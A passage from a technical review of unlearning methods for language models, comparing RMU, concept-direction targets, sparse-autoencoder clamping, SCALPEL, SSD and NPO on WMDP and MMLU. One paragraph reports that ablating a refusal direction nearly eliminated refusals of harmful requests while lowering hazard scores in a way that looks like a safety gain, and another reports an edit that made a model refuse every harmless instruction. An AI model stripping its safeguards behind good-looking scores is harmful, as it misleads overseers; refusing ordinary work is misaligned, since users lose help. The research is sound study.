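RMU and RA² differ in several ways, including the shape of the loss and the layers trained. A more controlled experiment keeps the RA² setup and rotates only the target. At 0 degrees, the target points towards the nearby anchors; at 90 degrees, in a random direction at right angles to them; and at 180 degrees, directly away from them.

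| Direction of the target | WMDP average | MMLU | With virus name | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (anchors) | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| 30° | 29.1 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 33.8 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 57.1 | 55.7 | 28.3 |
| 90° (random) | 28.5 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| −90° (opposite random direction) | 28.8 | 57.0 | 30.3 | 23.5 |
| 180° (away from anchors) | 29.3 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

This is the best evidence that the destination matters. WMDP and MMLU scores hardly change with the angle, so a developer who looked only at those would see no reason to prefer one direction. But accuracy with the virus name falls from 57.2% to 24.9%. The random direction and its opposite also differ by 16 points on that test, which suggests that the results of a method with a random target depend a good deal on which direction is chosen. Each angle has only one score, so part of that difference could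 be ordinary variation between runs.

### Concept directions and their side effects

A meaningful destination can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the forget set. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues did this on purpose, with many more concepts than the truthfulness vector mentioned earlier. They trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of prompts by their activations, for example harmful and harmless instructions, and used its weights, rescaled to length 1, as the concept direction w. They then tried two targets for forget text:

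addition: h₀ + c·w

ablation: h₀ − c·(h₀·w)·w

Addition has the same form as LUNAR's target. Ablation would remove the concept from the activation if c were 1, but Dang and colleagues used values from 11 to 120 in their main experiments and larger ones elsewhere. With c = 50, a component of 0.2 along the concept direction w becomes −9.8, so the operation flips the component's sign and makes it 49 times as large.

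The forget text still covered biology and cybersecurity, and the retain text was still WikiText. The table shows how addition affected unrelated behaviour, in percent.

| Concept direction | Behaviour measured | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (Llama-3-8B) | refuses harmless instructions | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Positive sentiment (Zephyr-7B) | recognizes negative reviews | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
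| Country to capital (Zephyr-7B) | gives the capital when the prompt doesn't specify the task | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| Japanese (Zephyr-7B) | uses Japanese when continuing English text | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Unlearning worked in all four cases, with WMDP averages between 25% and 32%. The refusal result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on standard benchmarks, because Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, as measured by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

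The likely cause is spillover. Any weight edit also affects text it wasn't aimed at, and here it shifts that text's activations some way along w. Later layers may respond little to a small random shift but strongly to a small shift towards refusal. The retain loss limits the shift only on text like Wikipedia articles, which differ a lot from a user's instructions.

A random direction also has side effects. After unlearning with one, Mistral-7B gave an answer other than "positive" or "negative" for 93% of positive film reviews. In a separate test of stereotypes, the same model chose the stereotyped answer 46.8% of the time after unlearning with another random direction, down from 60.8%. Side effects are easier to predict with a concept direction, but not entirely predictable. Dang and colleagues write that the country-to-capital direction leaves unrelated tasks unaffected, but Zephyr-7B's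 accuracy on antonyms fell from 6.1% to zero.

Text quality involves a similar trade-off. Dang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, compare the grammar of replies after unlearning. Concept directions often gave more grammatical replies than random directions to WMDP questions, but less grammatical replies to MMLU questions. The researchers suspect that a concept direction overlaps with concepts the model needs for benign text.

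Someone could also exploit the effect. Ablating the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B cut the share of harmful instructions the model refused from 98.1% to 1.9%, but also lowered its WMDP average from 58.7% to 38.4%, which looks like a safety improvement.

These results matter for LUNAR because a vector computed from harmful requests probably points partly towards refusal. LUNAR's retain text comes from the same dataset as its forget text, which should teach the model a sharper boundary than WikiText does, and Shen and colleagues report that performance on other tasks holds up. But MMLU scores barely changed for a model that refused everything, so a developer who uses LUNAR should also count refusals on ordinary instructions. Questions about fictitious things may be safer reference prompts than harmful requests.

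## Sparse autoencoders: switching off chosen features while the model runs

RMU, SRMU, LUNAR and RA² all train a model's weights. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and edit the activations each time the model runs. To edit selectively, the developer has to know which part of an activation carries the unwanted knowledge, and single feature dimensions don't reliably show this. Several run-time methods therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

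### Encoding and decoding an activation

A developer trains an SAE on activations from one layer of the language model. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, describe its two halves in this form:

encoder: f = σ(W·h + b)

decoder: h = f₁·v₁ + f₂·v₂ + … + b′ + error

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies σ, which sets low values to zero. The output f is a list with one non-negative number per learned feature. Each feature has a fixed direction v, and the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by its feature's value in f. The error is h minus this sum.

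Training penalizes both the size of the error and the number of active features, so only a few features are active on any one token, even though the SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions. The SAE that Muhamed and colleagues used has about 16,000 features, of which about 142 are active on an average token.

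SAE features should be cleaner units than raw dimensions because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A text that involves only the third concept, at strength 2, has the activation (1.2, 1.6). Both raw dimensions are active, so a method that scores dimensions would count both as important. An SAE that had learned the three directions could describe the same activation with a single feature at 2, and the sparsity penalty favours this over using the other two features.

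Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *SAEBench*. They tested how well a few learned features could predict a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a text. Every SAE clearly beat the same number of raw dimensions, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B. But learned features can have odd gaps. A feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest, because more specific features respond to those words instead. Switching off the feature would not affect the words it misses.

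### Selecting features by how often they fire

Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried SAEs for unlearning in October 2024, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. Their main rule for selecting features has four steps.

1. Run the forget text and the retain text through the model and the SAE, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Discard every feature that is active on more than a set share of retain tokens, for example 1%.
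3. Rank the remaining features by how often they are active on forget tokens.
4. Keep the top N.

With some invented firing rates and a 1% limit, the rule works like this:

| Feature responds to | Forget tokens | Retain tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 6% | 0.1% | first |
| Sentence endings | 12% | 11% | discarded |
| Mutation | 4% | 0.3% | second |
| Hospitals | 5% | 2% | discarded |

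Like SRMU's importance map, the rule compares activity on two sets of text, but it scores learned features and ignores how strongly they fire. Its results also depend on the choice of retain text. Farrell and colleagues used WikiText, which contains little biology of any kind, so a feature for harmless biology could easily pass the filter.

The next step is clamping, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value. Whenever a selected feature is active, the program sets it to a negative number −c, which changes the activation to:

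new h = h − (f + c)·v

In the two-dimensional example, clamping the third feature to −10 moves the activation from (1.2, 1.6) to (−6, −8), whereas setting it to zero would only remove the feature and give (0, 0). The edit should leave the rest of the original activation in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error. When Farrell and colleagues replaced Gemma-2-2B's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which omits this error, the next-token loss on web text rose by 0.86 even though they had not changed any feature.

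### One feature, then many

The first test used one feature in gemma-2b-it, an earlier Gemma model. Feature 9163 responds to text on natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It is active in a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats, mainly on the correct option, A.

With the feature set to zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when the clamp reached −10 to −15, and at about −20 the model gave the wrong answer, C, an equally high probability. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions dropped only when the clamp went below −30. The intervention worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the four options.

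The effect is precise, but it doesn't look much like forgetting. A model that had lost the fact would have low confidence in any answer, whereas this one became confident in a different answer. Setting the feature to zero failed, which also suggests that the model did not need the feature to answer and that the large negative value caused the change. The choice of feature still mattered. When Farrell and colleagues clamped random features that were active on the same prompt, some had no effect and others did widespread damage.

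They then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it and compared the results with RMU. Both methods could reach similar WMDP scores, but clamping hurt performance more on unrelated MMLU questions. Clamping raised the loss on web text less than RMU did, and the increase was smaller with 10 features than with 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve a great deal.

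A further experiment tested whether the features' directions mattered. The program detected the chosen features as before but pushed the activation along the directions of random features. This made unlearning much weaker in gemma-2-2b-it but made no difference in gemma-2b-it. In the latter model, the SAE may only have detected when to apply a disruptive push, much as RMU seems to do.

### Deciding when to intervene

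In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (March 2025), Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues kept the features but changed when to intervene, proposing two versions. Clamp Prime clamps a feature only when its value exceeds a small threshold. Refusal Clamp uses the selected features only as triggers. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it sets a different feature, which an automatic labeller had associated with refusal, to −500. They tested both on Gemma-2-2B, with MMLU questions from history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

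| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns into one score by multiplying the share of the MMLU margin above chance that survives by the share of the WMDP margin above chance that disappears. Refusal Clamp scores 0.82 and RMU 0.81, a difference that means little with only 725 MMLU questions. The table shows a familiar tradeoff, in which more forgetting on WMDP comes with more damage to MMLU accuracy.

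The new triggers may also have contributed less than their names suggest. The published settings for the best Clamp Prime model list an ordinary clamp, which acts on any value above zero, as in the 2024 method. Setting a refusal feature to a large negative value should push the model away from refusing, but the Refusal Clamp model produced gibberish under a prompt attack, so the push probably disrupts later layers as a random push would.

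Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which Muhamed and colleagues published a month later, makes one decision for the whole input. It calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If that share is higher than in 95% of the retain passages, it clamps all the selected features on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. For example, if selected features are active on 12 of a question's 40 tokens, the share is 30%. If the threshold set by the retain passages were 20%, the method would clamp the features on all 40 tokens.

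Muhamed and colleagues prove that such a threshold catches as many hazardous inputs as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the odds of an input being hazardous depend only on this share and never fall as the share rises.

They compared the methods on gemma-2-2b-it, using only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices, so the original model scores 100% on both tests. For each method, they report the setting that made the model forget the most while keeping at least 99% of its MMLU accuracy.

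| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping as in 2024 | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 |

The gain over the 2024 method is large, and most of it seems to come from the decision about the whole input. Without that decision, MMLU accuracy fell under strong clamps.

However, none of the four MMLU subjects is biology, so a filter that blocked every biology question would score just as well in this table. Muhamed and colleagues also built a version without forget or retain text by searching the features' written labels for "Biology" and taking the top 20, and it too beat RMU. This is an impressive way to find a topic, but its success makes it more likely that the method blocks the whole subject, including the introductory virology that RMU damages.

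### SCALPEL: training features for selectivity

All these methods use SAEs that other training runs had fitted to reproduce activations in general. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that this kind of training neglects narrow targets. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, the reconstruction loss is:

loss = Σ Eⱼ·(1 − Cⱼ)

Here Eⱼ is the average squared length of concept j's part of the activation, and Cⱼ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. Suppose general English style has E = 300 and facts about one author have E = 1. Capturing 1% more of the style then lowers the loss by 3, while capturing all the facts about the author lowers it by only 1.

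In a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues removed the main background directions from the forget activations and found a ratio of about 329 between those directions and what remained. Removing the largest shared part first makes a large ratio likely, but they report that a random split of the same data gave a far smaller one.

SCALPEL (September 2026) adds a contrastive loss to the SAE's training. The developer rewrites the facts about each author to be forgotten in many forms, using 16 templates and translation into other languages and back. The loss trains the SAE to give tokens about the same author similar features that differ from those of retain text and Wikipedia text. SCALPEL also divides the features into a shared block and a target block, and only features in the target block can be removed.

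The selectivity score of a feature for one author is:

s = m(author) / (m + ε)

The m terms are averages of the feature's activation times the length of its direction v, and ε is a small constant. The developer selects every feature whose score reaches a threshold s_min, or the best one if none does. While the model runs, the program subtracts each selected feature's contribution, multiplied by a strength α. Leaving aside a rescaling of the dimensions, this gives:

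new h = h − α·Σ f·v

A strength of 1 removes the features, and a higher strength pushes them below zero, as a negative clamp does. Inactive features contribute nothing, so most other text should pass through unchanged.

Zehavi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the edit for one author moves background activations on average:

average background shift ≤ α·Σ m ≤ (α / s_min)·Σ m(author)

The first step holds because the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. The second holds because the threshold requires each selected feature to be at least s_min times as active on the author as on the background. If α = 4, s_min = 10 and the selected features have author averages of 3, 2 and 1, background activations move by at most 2.4 on average, and activations on text about the author move by at most 24.

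Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound has several limitations. It covers only the average, so the activation of a particular background token can still move a long way if a selected feature fires strongly on it. The bound becomes looser as the developer selects more features, and it does not account for where a feature's direction points relative to the activations the model needs. Most importantly, it limits movement at one layer but does not limit changes in the model's answers, because a small shift at that layer may have a large effect on later ones, as the refusal experiment in the previous section suggests.

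Training for selectivity raised the score. The top five features per author averaged 1.9 with an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with a single-block contrastive SAE, and 24.5 with SCALPEL. Zehavi and colleagues then compared the methods on TOFU, the set of facts about fictitious authors. The table gives the best margin each method reached during tuning. The margin is the average probability of the correct answer on questions to keep, minus the same average on questions to forget.

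| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE, one block | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Contrastive training clearly helps. In the final comparison, over five complete runs per model, SCALPEL again did much better than the ordinary SAE and was competitive with RMU, though not clearly better. Selectivity rose sixfold from one block to two, but the margin didn't grow, so selectivity seems to matter only up to a point. When Zehavi and colleagues removed features one at a time, those with higher selectivity scores usually gave a better trade-off, but there were many exceptions.

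TOFU is also a favourable case, because each author is a small, well-defined target that the model learned through fine-tuning. Zehavi and colleagues have not yet tested SCALPEL on WMDP, and they expect its advantage over other methods to be smaller where the target makes up more of the activation.

### Larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary, with more learned features, might separate forget text from retain text more cleanly. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (November 2026) tested this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, using dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 features. They trained SAEs across the layers of four small models and weakened the features most specific to each TOFU author. Their selectivity measure, unlike SCALPEL's, is the rise in loss on forget text divided by the rise on retain text. Among the 2,048 features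 most specific to the author, overlap is the share of active features that are active on both texts.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K → 64K | Overlap, 4K → 64K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 0.89 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 0.97 → 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 0.90 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 0.91 → 0.74 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models but not the smallest. Hatua and colleagues attribute this to better separation of features. That explanation fits the results for GPT-2 Large well but fits those for GPT-2 Medium poorly, because overlap halved there while the gain in selectivity was uncertain (the 64K figure has a margin of ±0.86). Hatua and colleagues found no pattern in which layers worked best.

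A better ratio can also come with more damage. In the Llama model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 3.0 on retain text with the smallest dictionary and by 23.8 with the largest. The ratio improved only because the rise on forget text grew proportionally more, from 8.2 to 132.7.

Part of the effect may come from the SAE itself. Hatua and colleagues replaced each activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, and they had trained the SAEs only on retain text. These SAEs probably reconstruct activations less accurately on text about the forgotten authors, which would raise the loss on that text even with no features weakened. They don't report losses for a run with the SAE in place and all features intact, so we can't tell how much the reconstruction error contributes.

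Karvonen and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made features easier to label, but made most types of SAE worse at keeping a concept within a few features. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality.

### Inspecting the edit and getting around it

Because the base weights stay the same, a developer can undo any of these edits by not running it. The edits are also small enough to read. Khoriaty and colleagues store each of theirs in a four-kilobyte file that lists every selected feature with its value and a short description. The file for Refusal Clamp includes expected features, such as viral RNA and disease transmission, but also features for cybersecurity threats, mental health during the pandemic and safety rules in public spaces. A developer who noticed the unexpected features could delete them, which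 is impossible with RMU's weight changes.

The descriptions aren't always reliable, though. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) found two features in Gemma-2-2B that their selection rule linked to hazardous biology, although the descriptions mentioned flowers and financial crises. The first also responded to text on viral replication, and the second to text on poisoning and terrorism. Either the descriptions were incomplete or the features mixed several concepts. If they mixed concepts, switching them off would affect harmless text too.

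As with any run-time edit, the main weakness is that the protection exists only where the intervention is running. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore consider the approach suitable only for models with closed weights. The provider must also run the encoder on every request. With SCALPEL, forgetting something else later means retraining the SAE or adding a second one.

CRISP avoids this by using an SAE only during training. Ashuach and colleagues select features that are more active on hazardous text than on general biology, then train the model's weights to suppress those features on hazardous text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the WMDP biology score fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. With RMU, the two scores were 34.5% and 67.8%. The CRISP result is better evidence of selectivity than the run-time results because the second test covers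 a closely related subject. On cybersecurity, the same model forgot more with CRISP than with RMU, but scored slightly higher on computer science with RMU (55% against 53%).

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained the weights, in a model that writes by filling in masked words over several rounds. The training shrank the part of each activation along 64 directions at each of three layers. They compared directions from selected SAE features with directions from random SAE features and with entirely random directions, a control that most of this work lacks.

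| Directions | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Selected features | 26.8 | 60.3 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 62.2 |

Selected features produced the most forgetting and the most damage. Over a range of strengths, they gave no better trade-off between the two than random directions. At the strength in the table, the models gave empty replies to about 90% of cybersecurity prompts whether the directions were selected or random. Seo and Kim point out that a feature can be nearly inactive on retain text while its direction still carries information the model needs for that text. In the two-dimensional example, removing everything along (0.6, 0.8) would also change a text involving only the first concept, from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48).

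## Editing the weights directly: gradient ascent, dampening and saliency masks

Some unlearning methods train on the model's outputs, and others score individual weights and change those with the highest scores. Neither kind sets a target for activations. Chen and colleagues contrast SRMU with "indiscriminate" perturbation of weights. "Indiscriminate" could mean that a method changes weights without choosing among them or that it damages abilities it should have spared, and a method can have one of these faults without the other.

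### LLMU and SCRUB

LLMU, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines three losses. The main one is gradient ascent on the forget text, which makes that text less probable. A second trains the model to produce random, unrelated text in response to forget prompts, and a third keeps its outputs on normal text close to the original model's. When Li and colleagues adapted LLMU to hazardous biology and cybersecurity, they cut every sample to 200 characters. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that saves memory by training small added matrices instead of the full weights.

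SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, comes from image classification. It keeps the original model as a frozen teacher and trains a copy, the student. On forget data, training increases the difference between the student's output probabilities and the teacher's. On retain data, it reduces that difference and also trains the student on the ordinary task, which for a language model means predicting WikiText. Training alternates between the two. The difference on forget data has no upper limit, which is probably why Kurmanji and colleagues recommend stopping the forget steps early. Li and colleagues ran 600 steps and used forget text in only 300 of them.

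Neither method selects which weights to change, so both are "indiscriminate" in the first sense. But a plain gradient step still changes weights more if they have more influence on the forget text.

### How SSD selects and shrinks a weight

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) starts from the idea that networks store some training examples in specialized weights, while other weights are used for the data as a whole. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) looks for the specialized weights and shrinks them, with no further training.

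It measures a weight's importance to a dataset by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight for each example, squaring it and averaging. In statistics, these averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. With F_forget for a weight's importance to the forget set and F_all for its importance to all the training data, the rule is:

select the weight if F_forget > α · F_all

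β = min(λ · F_all / F_forget, 1)

new weight = β × old weight

Suppose a weight of 0.8 has F_all = 0.002 and F_forget = 0.05. With α = 10 and λ = 1, the values that Foster and colleagues used for their smaller network on the CIFAR image sets, the threshold is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. F_forget is above the threshold, so the rule selects the weight and multiplies it by β = 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04, which shrinks it from 0.8 to 0.032. If F_forget had been 0.015, the weight would have stayed at 0.8.

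With these settings, dampening is close to pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, although Foster and colleagues present it as a graded alternative. A selected weight has F_all / F_forget below 1/10, so β is below 0.1 and the weight loses at least 90% of its value. For face recognition, where the classes are more alike, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which removes at least 99.8%.

SSD worked well on the images it was built for. It made a ResNet-18 (a small image network) forget the rocket class in CIFAR-100 by changing only 1.7% of the weights, so it was hardly indiscriminate in the first sense. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, slightly above the 72.8% of a network retrained without rockets. SSD took two minutes, compared with thirty for retraining.

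### Why gradient ascent damages other abilities

For a token to which the model gives probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Gradient ascent raises this loss by lowering the token's logit (its raw score), and the gradient with respect to that logit has size 1 − p. This gradient grows as the model forgets the token, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, and the loss has no maximum at which training would settle. By comparison, the gradient of RMU's forget loss is zero once the activation reaches its target.

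The weights that make hazardous text improbable also process other text. In the linear-layer example from the first section, a retain output moved 56% as far as the forget output. If the forget output keeps moving, so does the retain output, unless a retain loss corrects it. Hazardous papers also consist largely of ordinary words. The push on predictable words such as "the" is weak at first because their probability p is high, but it grows as p falls.

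In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used plain gradient ascent, with no retain loss, to make a ResNet-18 image classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The network then misclassified 99.9% of that class, but its accuracy on the remaining training images was 38.9%, compared with 100% for a retrained network. When the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, gradient ascent barely changed the network, which misclassified 0.7% of those images, compared with 5.2% for a retrained one. The effect of gradient ascent depends heavily on the forget set and on when training stops.

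### The scores on Zephyr-7B

Li and colleagues tested all three methods on Zephyr-7B when they introduced RMU.

| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |

LLMU removed 11% of the model's above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology and 40% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. SSD removed 35% and 53%. Both methods did proportionally more harm to general knowledge than to the knowledge they were meant to remove. SCRUB did better, removing 51% and 21%, but it reduced the model's MT-Bench dialogue score almost to 1, the lowest possible, and LLMU reduced it to exactly 1. In the same comparison, RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by one point.

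SSD is the only one of the three methods that selects weights, and it lowered MMLU scores the most, although it kept more conversational ability than the other two. Selecting weights carefully evidently doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. This is probably because hazardous biology is harder to separate from other knowledge than a class of rocket pictures is from other images. The weights that matter most for biomedical papers may also matter for reading dense technical questions. Comparing against WikiText wouldn't show this overlap.

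The settings may also have made SSD less selective than its designers intended. Foster and colleagues used thresholds (α) between 5 and 50, while Li and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 5, with dampening constants (λ) from 0.00001 to 1. At a threshold of 0.1 and a constant of 0.01, a weight that mattered equally to forget text and retain text would lose 99% of its value. Li and colleagues chose these ranges after some manual exploration, so SSD may have forgotten too little at higher thresholds. They don't say which combination produced the published scores.

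The comparison has other weaknesses. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues had to supply new losses for both. They suggest that SCRUB may have done poorly because it needs most of the relevant training data, which nobody has for a whole field of science. LLMU was run on only 200 characters of each sample, perhaps 50 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues later reran RMU on up to 512 tokens of each biology paper.

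Li and colleagues also tuned the methods they compared with their own, trying 36 combinations of settings for LLMU, 36 for SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB. They plotted results from the whole search, using the first release of the benchmark, and their own method did best across it. But people who invent a method know better how to tune it than how to tune someone else's. They ran none of the three on the larger models because all three did so poorly on Zephyr-7B.

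Later papers, including the one on SRMU, repeat these scores without new runs, so the scores are now used more widely than the experiment justifies. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly reuses RMU's published scores, comparing them with its own runs on Zephyr-7B.

### NPO, which weakens the push

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is the best-known repair of gradient ascent. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls it a "simple drop-in fix". Preference optimization normally trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats forget text as the rejected response and does without the preferred one. If r is the probability of the forget text under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is:

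NPO loss = average over forget text of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

This β is a setting and has nothing to do with SSD's. The loss can't fall below zero, a bound that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits with preventing collapse. Differentiating it shows how. The update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by:

2 · r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1, so this factor is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. With β = 0.1, the factor is still 0.77 when the text is a hundredth as probable. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. The factor shrinks but never reaches zero, so NPO still has no endpoint like RMU's.

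With a suitable retain loss, methods of this family can match RMU on the standard tests. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, SimNPO, a variant that drops the comparison with the original model, lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP average to about 27% and left MMLU at 55.9%, compared with 56.8% for RMU. The wide gap of 2024 is therefore due more to LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, or to how Li and colleagues set them up, than to output losses in general.

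SimNPO was more sensitive than RMU to stray phrases from the forget set, which lowered its MMLU accuracy to between 29% and 34%. Adding noise during training raised accuracy to between 44% and 55% for the version with a squared-error retain loss, but by only three to six points for the version that compares output probabilities on retain text.

NPO also changes how a model ranks answers. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the biology questions in WMDP, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and ranked the options by the probability of their wording. The original model chose the new option 12% of the time, the RMU model 63% and the NPO model 94%. The NPO result is weak evidence of an admission of ignorance, because NPO makes biological wording improbable and so strongly favors any option without biology in it. When the NPO model wrote freely, it often produced gibberish.

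### Newer benchmarks with shared settings

A fairer test would have outsiders run every method on the same model. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) provides shared code for this, and its later version covers 13 methods and more than 450 released models. SimNPO and RMU did well in its comparison, though the ranking was sensitive to how the methods were evaluated.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked more directly at what gets damaged. They ran 12 existing methods on four models and proposed none of their own. For WMDP, they measured accuracy on the hazardous questions and on three neighbouring MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security). They also measured perplexity on hazardous text, on harmless text from the same fields, and on WikiText.

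The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy columns show the percentage of the original score that each method removed. The perplexity columns show the new perplexity divided by the original, so 1 means no change. Gradient difference is gradient ascent plus ordinary training on retain text, and DPO is preference optimization with both preferred and rejected responses.

| Method | Hazardous questions | Neighbouring subjects | Perplexity, hazardous text | Perplexity, same field | Perplexity, WikiText |
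|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 57.4 | 10^72 | 10^70 | 10^3 |
| Gradient difference | 55.1 | 59.0 | 10^72 | 10^70 | 10^2 |
| NPO | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10^31 | 10^30 | 1.1 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 22.9 | 10^30 | 10^29 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 9.3 | 6.6 | 10^31 | 10^28 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.9 | 10^4 | 10^2 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9 | 49.2 | 10^5 | 10^5 | 1.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to chance, but it did the same to neighbouring subjects and raised perplexity even on WikiText a thousandfold. On hazardous text, perplexity rose by a factor of 10^72, so the average loss per token rose by about 166, as expected when maximizing a loss with no upper bound. Training on retain text as well hardly helped.

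NPO is harder to judge. Its score on the neighbouring subjects fell 0.56 points for every point it fell on the hazardous questions, almost the same as RMU's ratio of 0.58. But NPO's hazardous score fell much less than RMU's, and damage to neighbouring subjects tends to grow as forgetting deepens, so the similar ratios don't show that the methods are equally precise. The three neighbouring subjects also contain only about 400 questions in total.

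NPO looks much worse on perplexity than on accuracy. Harmless biology and computing text became almost as improbable as hazardous text, which suggests that the model could no longer write about either field. It still answered most of the multiple-choice questions it had previously got right. Those tests compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so they can miss a collapse in the probability of other text. A developer who checked only MMLU and WikiText would not have noticed the damage.

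Ataee and Triantafillou also calculated how much unlearning changed the importance scores that SSD uses, across all the weights, for each kind of text. RMU changed the scores by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% for WikiText. NPO changed them by 6.1%, 12.2% and 1.9%, so by this measure it altered the model's handling of harmless biology and computing more than its handling of the hazardous material.

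This internal measure did not predict the loss of ability, though. Across the 12 methods, the gap in importance scores between hazardous and neighbouring text had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou point out that nobody has a ground truth for where a model stores knowledge, so they can't check the measure directly.

Their results also vary by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the importance scores for hazardous text more than those for neighbouring text. On Zephyr-7B it changed the scores for neighbouring text at least as much, and on Qwen3-32B it changed almost nothing. Precision seems to depend on the combination of method, model and settings. The settings also didn't suit every method. Three of the 12 had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, including the Random Steering Vector variant, which works on Zephyr-7B. All the methods trained LoRA matrices,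 unlike RMU as Li and colleagues ran it. The benchmark leaves out SCRUB and SSD, so it can't be used to correct their 2024 scores.

### SalUn and the weight saliency map

SSD shrinks the weights it selects. SalUn (saliency unlearning), which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead trains only the selected weights and freezes the rest. Its mask is the weight-level counterpart of SRMU's importance map. SalUn takes three steps.

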